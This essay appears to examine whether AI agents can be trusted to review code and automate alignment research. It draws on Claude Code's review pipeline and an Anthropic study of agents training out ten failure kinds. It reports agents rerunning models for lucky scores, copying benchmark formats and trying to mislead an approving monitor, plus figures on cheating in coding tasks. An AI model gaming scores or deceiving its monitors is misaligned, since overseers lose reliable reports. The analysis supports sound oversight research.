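Some software teams no longer read all their code. In 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, published five steps of AI adoption, which rentierdigital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level* (2026) turns into a self-test. In the later steps, people spend less time reviewing code and more time improving the specifications and background information that agents receive. At step three, where Cherny placed Anthropic, a team that finds a mistake asks what information the model lacked rather than whether anybody had read the code. This approach requires agents to verify their own work from end to end, and Cherny advises teams to make sure they can trust those checks before they automate more.

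The best evidence for this approach comes from the Claude Code team. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Claude also runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the earlier conversation. Other agents then search for bugs and vote on each finding. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. New features go to Anthropic's staff first, and the team can quickly switch them off. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

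That is impressive, though the number of bad changes may not have fallen. If the team went from undoing 5% of 1,000 changes to undoing 3% of 2,000, it would have undone 60 changes instead of 50. The figure also counts only faults that somebody noticed. Users complain when a button stops working, but nobody complains about a probe result of 66%, even if it is wrong. A low rate of undone changes is therefore good evidence that visible faults are rare, but weak evidence that silent ones are.

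All the reviewing agents that Wang describes are Claude models. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's reply, examines 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. In one case, an empty source of passwords and keys had passed a pre-release check, so the software kept using old ones. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. The numbers are rough, since 12 of the 29 cases came from a single large change and some of the bugs were introduced between the two reviews. They still suggest that votes from copies of one model are weaker evidence than they seem.

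In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says that people still review work that needs expertise, and that verification, review and security have replaced writing code as the bottleneck. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) argues that people needn't read every line, but that a person must be responsible for each decision to release a change. That is harder without an overview of the code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete one.

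Anthropic offers an automated reviewer that checks whether a report's claims match the record of the work, but it doesn't rerun analyses or judge whether the method suited the question. It could therefore catch a misreported number but would probably miss the padding fault.

### Anthropic's test on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested automated alignment research on problems with measurable results. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks on which the agents tried to improve the models' scores, and one held-out test that the agents never saw.

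| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New dataset with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | Unseen family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | New games from a benchmark the agents also optimised |
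| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New dataset with other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | A regulation left out of the optimised part of a benchmark |
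| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote its training code and submitted a trained model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The agents could build on one another's results but couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model.

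A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a model that went from 60% to 70% closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the method scored 25%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so scores of 10%, 20% and 40% gave the cube root of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 20%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

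The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost every setting in Petri, an audit in which one AI talks to the model in scenarios it invents and another scores the conversation. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave. But more progress on the benchmarks didn't always bring more safety in the audit. For deception, the best method on the benchmarks scored 5.7 on a ten-point scale of bad behaviour, while a middling one scored 5.4.

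Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% on a third. Three teams that each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on the others.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores will usually be too high, as Chen,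 Wen and Kirchner point out. They treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods, which is fair, but it doesn't establish that the agents are better researchers.

Claude Sonnet 5 also created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised for the audit itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the held-out results.

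A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to get a higher score by chance, as agents did in the leaderboard projects described earlier. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one type of cheating. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, so if the monitor missed half the cases, the true rate would be about 5%.

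### Which coding errors the held-out tests would expose

Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't plant coding errors, so the table below is an inference from how they designed the tests.

| Error | Would the held-out tests expose it? |
|---|---|
| Training code that has no effect or makes behaviour worse | Yes, because the score wouldn't rise |
| Training data that copies one benchmark | Usually, because the gain wouldn't carry over |
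| Faulty scoring on one benchmark | Usually, for the same reason |
| Faulty scoring code that every benchmark uses | Not reliably |
| A method that works for a different reason than its description gives | No |
| A fault that makes a good method score badly | No, because the agents would drop the method first |
| A moderate loss of general ability | No |

Benchmarks that share scoring code have the same problem as five studies that share one module, because a single error can affect all of them. Suppose the code rejects any answer with a dollar sign, as one of the maths graders did. Training that happened to remove dollar signs would raise scores on both the optimised benchmarks and the held-out one without improving the model's answers. The Petri audit offers some protection because it scores whole conversations in a different way. But its judge is a Claude model, so it may miss some of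 the same problems as the agents and any benchmarks that Claude models grade.

The held-out tests show whether a trained model behaves better, but not why. If an agent wrote that its method taught the model to distinguish true premises from false ones, but a bug had removed half of that training data, the model might still improve, and the explanation would mislead any researcher who relied on it. To prevent this, a second monitor rejected any method whose description differed materially from its code. So even this study, which had unusually good outcome measures, relied on a check of the code. A model did the checking, and nobody measured how many mismatches it missed.

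The check on general ability was weaker. A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of three ability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 questions and a score near 75%, each interval extends about six points either way, so a drop of less than about 12 points usually passes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no single drop was large enough to fail. If the training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about 0.1% of the time. The ten results aren't fully independent, since some share a starting model, but together they suggest that training made the models worse at following precise instructions.

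The benchmarks themselves could also contain errors. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. If a grader misjudged 5% of responses, the chance of seeing no mistake among 25 would be:

0.95^25 ≈ 28%

Flaws like this matter less when several benchmarks agree, provided that the flaws are unrelated.

### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about whether researchers can judge an outcome without reading the code. They often can for a trained model, because they can test it on something new whatever code produced it. But a probe's only outcome is a number, and its reliability depends on the code that calculated it. Anthropic's results are therefore much better evidence for automating the training of safer models than for automating interpretability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make a similar distinction and warn that their findings may not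 extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

People also disagree about whether checkers will improve faster than the work gets harder. Checkers' recall has risen quickly, as the tests on policy papers showed. Newer models also tend to cheat less on a fixed test. The cheating rate on impossible coding tasks fell from 45% for earlier Claude Opus models to 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. But developers give better models longer tasks. METR found that at least 16% of successful runs on its tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. On SpecBench, a coding benchmark, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests in the worst tenth of cases widened by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code length. Most of those failures were overlooked edge cases or features that didn't work together, and few were deliberate exploits.

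Checkers will need to miss a smaller share of errors if agents take on projects that contain more of them. If a project contains two errors and a checker misses 15% of them, 0.3 errors get through on average. If a project contains 20 errors, the checker must miss no more than 1.5% to keep that average. It must also catch choices that are wrong only because of what the researcher wanted to know, which few benchmarks test.

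Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents more reliable on such judgements, and both have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. Checking this would require judging the harder task. Developers could also break a large judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AIs debate it. Some parts would still need difficult judgement, and nobody has a good method for recombining parts whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest two ways to measure progress. Agents could continue research projects whose outcomes are known but too recent to be in their training data, and one team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with an agent's help.

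The amount of harm a missed error does may matter most. Suppose skipping a review carries a 1% chance of missing an error. If fixing the error later takes an eight-hour day, the average loss is about five minutes, and an hour's review isn't worth it. If the error wastes 2,000 hours of work, the average loss is 20 hours, and the review is clearly worthwhile. Claude Code is close to the first case because its team can quickly undo a change. But the harm from a safety assessment that leads to the release of a misaligned system may have no upper limit.

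Much alignment research is less critical than that, since a failed attempt to make a small model less sycophantic wastes little. The Claude Code team already requires human approval for changes to some parts of its software, such as billing and automatic updates, while other changes may need none. Researchers could likewise require human approval for code that many studies share and for any result that a release decision depends on. In the earlier example, if a careful review cut the chance of a fault in the shared module from 10% to 1%, all five studies would be ten times less likely to fail together, and people would have to read only one module.
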